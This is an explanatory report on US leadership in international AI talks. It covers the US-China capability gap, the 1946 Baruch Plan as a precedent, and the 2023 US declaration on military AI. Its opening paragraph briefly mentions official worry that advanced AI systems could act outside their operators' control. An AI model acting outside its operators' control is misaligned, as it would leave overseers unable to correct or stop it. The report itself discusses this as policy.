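# US leadership in opening international dialogues on AI, and the case for and against it

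## What it means for the United States to open a dialogue on AI

Governments have negotiated over artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles on transparency and accountability in AI, and more than 50 countries have since taken them up. From 2023 the talks turned to the most advanced systems, which governments worried could help people mount cyberattacks or build weapons, or could act outside their operators' control.

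The United States has started some international talks on AI, joined others, refused some and restarted others. It put forward a declaration on military AI in 2023 and met Chinese officials to discuss AI in 2024. It also sponsored a United Nations resolution, attended a series of summits but refused to sign the statement from one of them, and formed a coalition on the AI supply chain. In 2026 it began a new dialogue with China. The nearest precedent dates from 1946, when the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. People who study this record disagree about whether the leading state is the right one to open such talks, partly because they use terms imprecisely.

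### Dialogue, coordination and leadership

A dialogue means repeated official talks between governments on a stated subject, whether or not they end in an agreement. A government opens a dialogue when it proposes the talks, hosts them, or writes the first draft for negotiation, and different governments may do each of these. Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from rival states, do not count as dialogue, though the participants often report back to their governments.

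Coordination goes further than dialogue because it requires governments to change what they do in response to what others have said or promised. Two governments that announce they both care about AI safety and then carry on as before have held a dialogue. They would be coordinating if, for example, one kept an AI system out of a weapon because the other had promised to do the same. Outsiders often struggle to tell which has happened, partly because each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, known as a readout, and these may differ.

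Leadership is the hardest of the three words to define. It often just means being ahead in the technology, but Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, argue that a state leads when others accept the rules and standards it proposes, and that buying or copying its products does not amount to such acceptance. They compare Usain Bolt, who ran faster than anyone in history but whose competitors did not regard him as their leader, with Sebastian Coe, who also won Olympic gold but came to lead athletics later, as president of the sport's governing body.

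Leadership can also mean bringing other governments together for talks and keeping them there. Britain did this when it held the first AI safety summit in 2023, though its AI industry was far smaller than America's. Leadership can also mean setting an example at home, where a government restrains its own companies or armed forces first and invites others to do the same. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, so a good example may persuade governments to sign a treaty but not to comply with it. An example can also fail to attract followers. Fang and Zhang describe the European Union as ahead of everyone in regulating AI, yet not a leader, because few governments outside the Union have followed its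 model.

Advocates of American leadership tend to combine these meanings. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), from a commission that the Washington think tank convened, calls on the United States to do three things that a government could do separately: keep its lead in capabilities, build up its allies' capacity to develop and govern AI, and give its own citizens clear safeguards.

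### The forms that official talks take

Talks may be bilateral (between two states), plurilateral (among a chosen group) or multilateral (open to all states). Within those types, six forms recur in AI diplomacy.

| Form | An example | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-power talks | US–China talks on AI, 2024 | Let the two strongest states speak frankly and in private | Commit anyone else, or easily survive a quarrel between the two |
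| Declaration open to signature | US declaration on military AI, 2023 | Gather many states quickly around one text | Compel those who sign to do anything |
| UN General Assembly resolution | US-sponsored resolution on AI, 2024 | Put on record what nearly all states will accept | Create legal duties or check conduct |
| Technical network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Let government testers compare methods and results | Oblige ministers to act on the results |
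| Supply-chain coalition | Pax Silica | Steer investment, materials and trade rules among members | Reassure the states outside it |
| Summit | The meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 | Give leaders a deadline and an audience | Follow up, unless another host takes over |

None of the forms in the table creates binding law by itself. A treaty would, and the United States sought one with its 1946 offer, but nothing comparable exists for advanced AI.

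### Why the question falls on the United States

The companies that build the most capable models are largely American. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The leading designers of AI chips, Nvidia above all, are also American, although factories in Taiwan make most of their products. US export controls limit the supply of these chips to Chinese developers, who buy, rent or smuggle them where they can.

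The result is a wide gap in computing power. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top US labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

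China is nonetheless close behind. A fair estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is about seven months, with most estimates between six and nine. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind the leading US models. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that works on AI risk, gives a figure of six and a half months in *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the lag may reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These estimates are not fully independent, since commentators often start from Epoch AI's figure, as ChinaTalk does.

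Some accounts describe a much smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. In a trial where seven models had to build an online coffee shop, most produced a fully working site. Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

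A model that scores only a few percent below another can be several months behind it. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, 5 percent below the 152.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the same month. But OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 144.9 in April, more than seven months earlier. Percentages of an index score also depend on where the scale begins, so months are the better guide to how long a lead lasts. Easy tasks hide differences too, and for models of this class a shop website is an easy task. The gap reappears on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with the strongest cyber skills of any that can be freely downloaded,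 matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months before.

The measured gap may understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but ChinaTalk argues that US labs often hold back their best models for months while Chinese labs release theirs quickly, which would add perhaps two months to the gap. Chinese labs also benefit from following, because they train on the outputs of US models (distillation) and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would trail by 13 or 14 months.

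A seven-month lead gives Washington something to offer and something to withhold. But China will probably reach any given capability within a year, so dangers that US companies discover today would soon appear in Chinese models too. Most people conclude that the two governments have to talk. ChinaTalk argues instead that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for a deal. If US labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might barely shift.

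### The security dilemma and confidence-building measures

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the second state responds in kind. This can start a contest that neither side wants. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. In AI, Washington may restrict chip sales to keep a margin of safety, and Beijing may see an attempt to hold China down and hurry to build its own chips and models. Washington may then take those chips and models as proof that its margin was too thin. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes the American side of this dynamic. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States could do this once it was further ahead, but none had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. Conversations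 on one trip are weak evidence, but they are consistent with US policies, which Qian reads as aiming for the largest lead possible.

A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that rivals will misread each other, but does not limit their weapons or technology. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, and in 1988 they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Neither agreement reduced their arsenals. The equivalent for AI is an incident channel, which one government uses to warn another of a serious AI accident or attack. Such measures suit rivals who distrust each other because neither has to give up an advantage, but for the same reason they do not slow the race itself.

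### Eight claims about American leadership

The argument over who should open the talks centers on eight claims, four on each side, and each suggests evidence to look for in the record.

Supporters' first argument is that other governments come when the United States invites them, because they want its technology and markets or depend on its military protection. Fang and Zhang count all three among the reasons states choose whom to follow. China has its own reason to come, since its AI companies need American chips. So for any set of talks, one should ask who came and whether they would have come if another country had hosted.

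The United States can also write the first draft. It has many of the world's AI specialists and easy access to AI companies, and whoever writes the draft decides what everyone else must argue about. Fang and Zhang say the United States played a key part in the OECD principles of 2019. That role should be judged by how much of the American wording remained in the final text and whether it was worth keeping.

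US leadership can also reassure rivals. The leading country gives up the most by showing restraint because it has an advantage to lose, which makes its restraint harder to dismiss as talk. If Washington limits itself first, a rival has better reason to believe that the United States is not preparing to race ahead, and the security dilemma may ease. This claim holds in a given case only if the United States gave something up before others did and someone responded.

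The last claim in favour is that no agreement on advanced AI works without the United States. If every frontier model comes from one country, a pact among all the others covers none of those models. What could the remaining governments still achieve where the United States stayed away?

Critics respond that the US lead undermines the offer, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone stopped or slowed down. Qian quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls both for slowing down and for keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible." A reader in Beijing could easily see this as a plan to make American primacy permanent. The test for any proposal is who would be ahead ten years later if every government complied.

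Critics also say that American groups exclude some countries, and that this provokes rival forums, meaning bodies or meetings that a state sets up to compete with one led by another. Fang and Zhang sum up US policy as open to its followers and decoupled from its competitors. In early 2021, Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence* was already recommending cooperation among "like-minded democracies", partly as a response to China. To judge whether a coalition provoked a rival forum, one has to establish whom it left out, what they built afterwards, and whether they had planned to build it anyway.

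A third objection concerns whose interests the agenda serves, and some of the evidence comes from the agenda's supporters. *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025) recommends technical exchanges with Britain and Canada, in part so that their rules do not put US companies at a disadvantage. Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, had by then moved to the company Scale AI. Brookings warned in 2021 of foreign regulation that might discriminate against American firms. The Atlantic Council commission included people from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, although the think tank says it kept control of the conclusions. None of this makes a proposal wrong, but it is a reason to ask which companies would gain from each text and what Washington left out of it.

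Finally, critics say that American policy reverses with elections. When Brookings wrote in 2021, a new administration was promising to re-engage with the world while trust in the United States was low. Four years later, Knight wrote that Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, and the American refusal to sign its joint statement, may have left allies afraid of being abandoned. A government that signs a US-drafted text has to guess what the next president will do with it. Readers can judge this risk by checking how much of a commitment remained a year after the next inauguration.

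## The Baruch Plan of 1946, an earlier offer from the leading state

The AI talks are too recent to settle most of these claims, but the outcome of an earlier US offer is known. After the Second World War, the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons and offered, on conditions, to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about AI and other similarly powerful technologies.

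Scientists were the first to propose international control of atomic weapons. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on controlling it, but neither did. Officials became more receptive after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. That December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to propose a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which would work out how to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The UN set up the commission in January 1946, before the United States had decided what to propose to it.

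### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee recruited five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and four executives, including David Lilienthal, who chaired the group. The consultants delivered their plan in March 1946.

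*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. States could still do safer work under licence. The report rejected the simplest scheme, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for weapons, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other operator would be in breach, whatever the motive.

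They also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would alert the others, who could respond using the plants on theirs.

One part of the plan relied on a technical mistake. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the element so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. They admitted that a skilled state could undo this, other scientists soon attacked the idea, and denaturing has never worked as the consultants hoped.

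### Baruch's changes and his speech

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their plan, leaving more of the mining and refining to private industry. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement or the veto that each of the five great powers held in the UN Security Council. Baruch added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure" penalties that no great power could block.

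Baruch presented the plan to the Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the text of the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would make its concessions only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy.

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, lists this condition among Baruch's changes, though the earlier plan already had most of the sequence. Acheson's committee had written in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal or when the Authority opened. The consultants had put control of raw materials first and assured American readers that their country would still be ahead if the plan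 collapsed halfway. They left the timing of the later steps to negotiation, whereas Baruch required working controls and penalties before the United States disarmed.

### The Soviet answer and the vote

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council, with its veto, would oversee the system.

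The Soviet position moved a little during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, reports that in October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. A General Assembly committee then unanimously passed an American resolution on reducing armaments, which included most of the changes that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had asked for but left open who would disarm first.

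At the end of December, 10 of the Commission's 12 members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In a telegram to Moscow, published by the Wilson Center (1946), Gromyko reported the majority's reasoning that a ban alone could not protect the states that complied, so it had to be part of a treaty with full inspection and control. The Soviet government objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote changed nothing. The Commission admitted deadlock in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November. The number of atomic weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

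### The sequencing problem

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without national atomic weapons, but they disagreed about who would give up what first and who would verify it. This sequencing problem arises whenever rivals have to disarm in steps, because each step weakens one side more than the other.

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would first open its territory to a survey of uranium and thorium, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its ore and of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Washington could have left after the survey with the information it wanted, having given up little.

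The survey was also a military risk to the Soviet Union. Some American generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet atomic programme before it produced a bomb, but military planners did not know where the targets were, and inspectors would have found out.

The Soviet order, with the bombs destroyed first, shifted the danger to the United States, which had sent most of its army home and relied on the bomb to deter an invasion of Western Europe. If it had destroyed its bombs within three months, it would have had no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was. This was an acute security dilemma. The same inspection that would reassure one government could expose the other to attack, so better drafting could not have removed the conflict.

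An American draft from December 1945 had allowed later stages to start before earlier ones were complete, which might have spread the risk more evenly. Baruch focused instead on removing the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would face a possible war whatever the voting rules were. After telling Americans that removing the veto was essential, Baruch had little room to compromise.

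### Was the offer sincere, and could any offer have worked?

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, every sign suggests that the consultants believed the plan they wrote could work, but the people who negotiated were much less sincere. Truman was interested in early 1946 but had lost hope by the middle of the year, after disputes over Iran, Turkey and Soviet spying, and his administration then kept talking mainly for propaganda. Baruch thought his plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and he preferred no deal to a weaker one. The historian Shane Maddock, whom they cite as an alternative view, judges Baruch more harshly and sees the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy from the start.

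Historians also disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe think not, because any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, a late recollection but one consistent with the crash programme. But the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

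Other critics put more of the blame on Washington. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) faults American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Oppenheimer thought Washington should have approached Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on UN meetings, and called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Summerscales adds that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the consultants' version before it rejected Baruch's.

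The consultants' version is unlikely to have fared better, given Stalin's programme, since it too would have required Soviet territory to be open to foreigners while American factories went on making bombs. But the episode did not test one part of the case for a leading state going first, which is whether American restraint would have reassured Moscow. The United States showed no restraint in advance, and it tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the Commission was meeting.

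Officials who were confident of a long American lead saw restraint as unnecessary. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

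### Two smaller agreements that lasted

In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to build weapons. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The Agency inspects nuclear sites and gives technical help, but it does not own the world's mines and plants, as the Authority would have. Summerscales notes that France, India and Pakistan received peaceful assistance and later built bombs. Even so, Backovsky and Bryson count the wider system among America's strategic successes in *Going Nuclear?*.

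The Moscow–Washington hotline, a teletype link, followed in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The US–China incident channel of 2026 is a similar measure.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Like atomic energy in 1946, AI has both civilian and military uses, so governments cannot simply ban it. The problem of who acts first is also much the same. If the United States slowed its AI companies first, it would want proof that China had slowed too, and China might fear that inspectors would learn the location and strength of its best computing centres.

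Backovsky and Bryson wrote in 2023 that American strength in AI was strongly comparable to the country's early nuclear dominance, but the US had a nuclear monopoly in 1946 and now leads in AI by about seven months. The smaller lead could make a bargain easier, because two governments in similar positions can give up similar things at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power among the conditions that might have saved the 1946 talks. But a government only a few months behind may also prefer to catch up before it signs anything, as Stalin did when the Soviet Union was much further behind.

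AI also differs in who owns it. In 1946 the US government owned the bombs and the factories that made them, so Baruch could offer to hand them over. Private companies build the leading AI models and sell them around the world. Washington would have to regulate those companies, and stopping would cost them income, whereas atomic energy had almost no commercial value in 1946. More nuclear weapons also add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no such threshold for AI, so a state may never feel that it has enough.

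The most difficult difference to overcome is that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and visit the plants that process it, but an AI model is a file that people can copy. Backovsky and Bryson reply that all computing depends on physical chips, electricity and buildings, and US export controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. Their argument is right about training a frontier model, which takes large data centres that governments can find. It is weaker once the model exists, because people can then move the file to other machines.

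Physical bottlenecks can also disappear. Groves believed in December 1945 that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output, and the consultants built their plan on control of the ore. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was far more common than previously thought, which made control of the mines unworkable. An AI agreement that relied on counting advanced chips would face the same risk if China learned to make enough of its own, or if developers found ways to train dangerous models with fewer.

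## The US declaration on military AI, 2023 to 2026

When the United States opened talks on military AI in 2023, it asked for much less than it had in the Baruch Plan. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a short, non-binding list of good practices that any government may endorse. The State Department issued it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at a summit that the Netherlands and South Korea organised. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, invited "all states" to join, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*.

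The declaration invited other countries to adopt rules that the Pentagon had largely written for US forces. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, under the first Trump administration, and NATO followed with similar ones. In January 2023 the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, describes the declaration as an international version of these texts.

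### What the ten measures ask of states

The February 2023 version of the declaration had twelve practices. The State Department revised it that November, and the current text has ten measures, lettered A to J.

| Measure | What states should do |
|---|---|
| A | Make sure their armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep military AI within international law, and consider how AI could protect civilians better |
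| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons |
| D | Work actively to minimise unintended bias |
| E | Make sure that staff take appropriate care when they develop, deploy or use these systems |
| F | Use methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can understand and audit |
| G | Train the people who use or approve a system to know its limits and not to trust it blindly |
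| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them |
| I | Test each system rigorously for those uses throughout its life, and check that systems which keep learning do not lose their safety features |
| J | Build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |

The measures apply to all military uses of AI, including payroll, logistics, intelligence analysis and software that suggests targets. UN talks on autonomous weapons cover a much narrower set of systems.

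Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain the wording line by line. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration, and the two wrote to promote it, so their commentary is a better guide to what the drafters meant than to what the text achieved. They note that measure F gives no one outside a country's own defence establishment a right to see how a system works, and that measure D covers only "unintended" bias because an army might, for example, deliberately build promotion software that favours people with language skills.

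The wording gives governments wide discretion. Six of the ten measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides for itself what that means. No measure bans any weapon or requires a person to approve each attack. The February version included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November revision left it out.

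Endorsing governments also promise to carry out the measures, announce their support publicly and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. They agree to keep meeting and to encourage other states to join. The declaration creates no legal obligations and has no inspections, reporting deadlines or penalties.

### How support grew, and who stayed out

For the first eight months, Washington could not name another government that had endorsed the declaration. On 1 November 2023, the day Britain's AI safety summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. By 13 November, 45 other countries had joined the United States, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. Later that month, Vergun's Pentagon news article *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) put the total at 47. The total reached 54 by March 2024, according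 to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

That month the State Department held a first full meeting at the University of Maryland. It lasted two days and drew 161 people from 60 countries. Of the 60 governments, 46 had endorsed the declaration and 14 came as observers. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that they set up three working groups:

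- The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered defined uses, testing and safeguards (measures H to J).
- Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and appropriate care (E to G).
- Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal review, senior officials and bias (B to D).

The agenda relied heavily on the Pentagon's methods, including a free online toolkit for checking AI projects. American officials said they did not want to impose US standards and expected to learn from others, especially Ukraine, which was already using AI in war. The meeting may have had a modest practical effect before it began. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that governments had to work out which of their agencies dealt with military AI before choosing whom to send. The plan was to meet every year, with a different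 country as host, and to hold the second meeting in 2025.

The United States' closest allies endorsed the declaration, as did Singapore, Turkey, Libya, Malawi and San Marino. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries did not. Analysts told Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. The declaration therefore had little chance of easing the security dilemma between the United States and its main rivals. It might still reduce accidents within an allied force or help a smaller army avoid buying a badly tested system. But an American commander could not rely on it to predict how a Chinese or Russian system would behave.

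### The Dutch and South Korean summits

China signed a text in The Hague in February 2023, but not the American declaration. The text came from a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea had started. Companies, academics and campaigners attend these summits alongside governments, and each one has produced a voluntary document.

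| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In February 2023 China signed the Dutch-hosted Call to Action but not the American declaration. The host may not be the only reason, because the two texts also differed in substance. The Call to Action mostly committed governments to keep talking and invited them to write national policies, which required no concessions from Beijing. The Seoul document had 20 actions, and China rejected it mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on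 Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Two months later China accepted a similar principle in a joint statement with the United States, and the November 2026 understanding on human involvement also came from talks between the two. China therefore seems to object to the forum as well as the wording.

Russia is missing from all three lists. The organisers did not invite it to The Hague, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

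Neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome of the summit in A Coruña, Spain. The United States had been active at the first two summits, but it did not try to shape the discussion at this one. Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. He presented China's idea of "human-centered" military AI, according to the Chinese readout summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

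Of the 85 states that attended the summit, 35 endorsed the document on the day, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly. In Dawn's version of that report (2026), the Dutch minister spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma". All governments might be safer if they all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, adds that the summit took place months late and had lost momentum.

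The lower total suggests that American participation had helped persuade other governments to sign, although the strain between Washington and Europe makes that effect hard to isolate. The substance of the US declaration fared better. Like measures B and F, the A Coruña document has its signatories carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and keep audit trails throughout a system's life. These ideas also appear in earlier NATO and REAIM texts, so the United States cannot claim sole credit, but many governments now treat them as normal, even when Washington declines to sign.

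### Whether the declaration is still in use

In practice the United States has abandoned the declaration, although there is no sign that it formally withdrew. Just Security reported shortly before the A Coruña summit that the process "stopped" with the change of administration in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn describe the declaration's training and assistance work as "previously done" and suggest that the REAIM summits take it over. Horowitz worked on AI policy at the Pentagon under President Biden and would probably have known if the work was continuing.

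Two American statements at the United Nations omitted the declaration, although citing it would have supported the American position. In October 2025, the United States claimed in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that it sets the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". The next month it voted against a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI whose predecessor it had supported in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote*, it rejected any UN control over AI but welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", which the declaration was an example of.

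The administration has not disowned the Pentagon's ethical principles, and in the same explanation of vote it boasted that the US military was the first to adopt such principles. But it has lost interest in promoting them abroad. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and, as Just Security notes, sets no limit on AI beyond "any lawful use".

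Critics of US leadership say its commitments last only until an election, and the declaration is a clear example. The other governments' endorsements still stand, and those governments can keep following the ten measures. But the United States ran the process, and there is little sign that Austria, Bahrain, Canada or Portugal kept the working groups going without it.

### Did it set a norm or hold back a treaty?

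Supporters of the declaration emphasise its speed. Governments began discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. A formal group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017, but it decides by consensus and its members still disagree about which weapons to include. The United States got 54 governments to support a text in 13 months by inviting only those that were willing. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the result a "blueprint for a growing consensus". Horowitz and Kahn argue that armed forces are adopting AI now and want practical advice on using it safely, which slow UN talks do not provide.

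The declaration quickly spread a common vocabulary, but it is much less clear whether it changed what militaries do. The public record suggests that it produced dialogue but not coordination. That record consists mainly of meetings, working groups and demonstrations of American tools, and includes no case of a government delaying or redesigning a system because of what another had promised.

Campaigners for a treaty had a more serious complaint. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, called the February 2023 text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty on autonomous weapons. Most states in the Geneva talks wanted binding rules, but the United States had opposed them for years and in 2021 had suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead. A voluntary declaration lets governments look active without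 accepting limits, and it implies that existing law is enough. If enough governments settle for it, pressure for a treaty may fade. A 2025 report by the UN Secretary-General recorded a milder concern, that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the effort and weaken more inclusive talks.

The State Department denied any such aim. Its official told Breaking Defense that the Geneva talks were important, but that disagreement there should not stop governments from making progress elsewhere. The later behaviour of the endorsing states supports the denial, since endorsing the US text evidently did not satisfy some of them. In September 2025, 42 states in the Geneva group said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists them, and at least eight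 had endorsed the American declaration: Austria, the Dominican Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, New Zealand and Portugal. Austria led one of the declaration's working groups while also sponsoring the main UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

The timing also counts against the objection. The United States voted for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, when the declaration was active, and against it in 2025, after work on the declaration had stopped. Under President Biden, the United States pursued the voluntary declaration and took a more cooperative attitude to UN talks. Both ended under President Trump, so the change of president probably explains more of the change in vote than the declaration does.

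The treaty's main obstacle is the consensus rule. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), campaigners mostly blamed Russia, which never endorsed the declaration. New Zealand and Austria were among the seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations.

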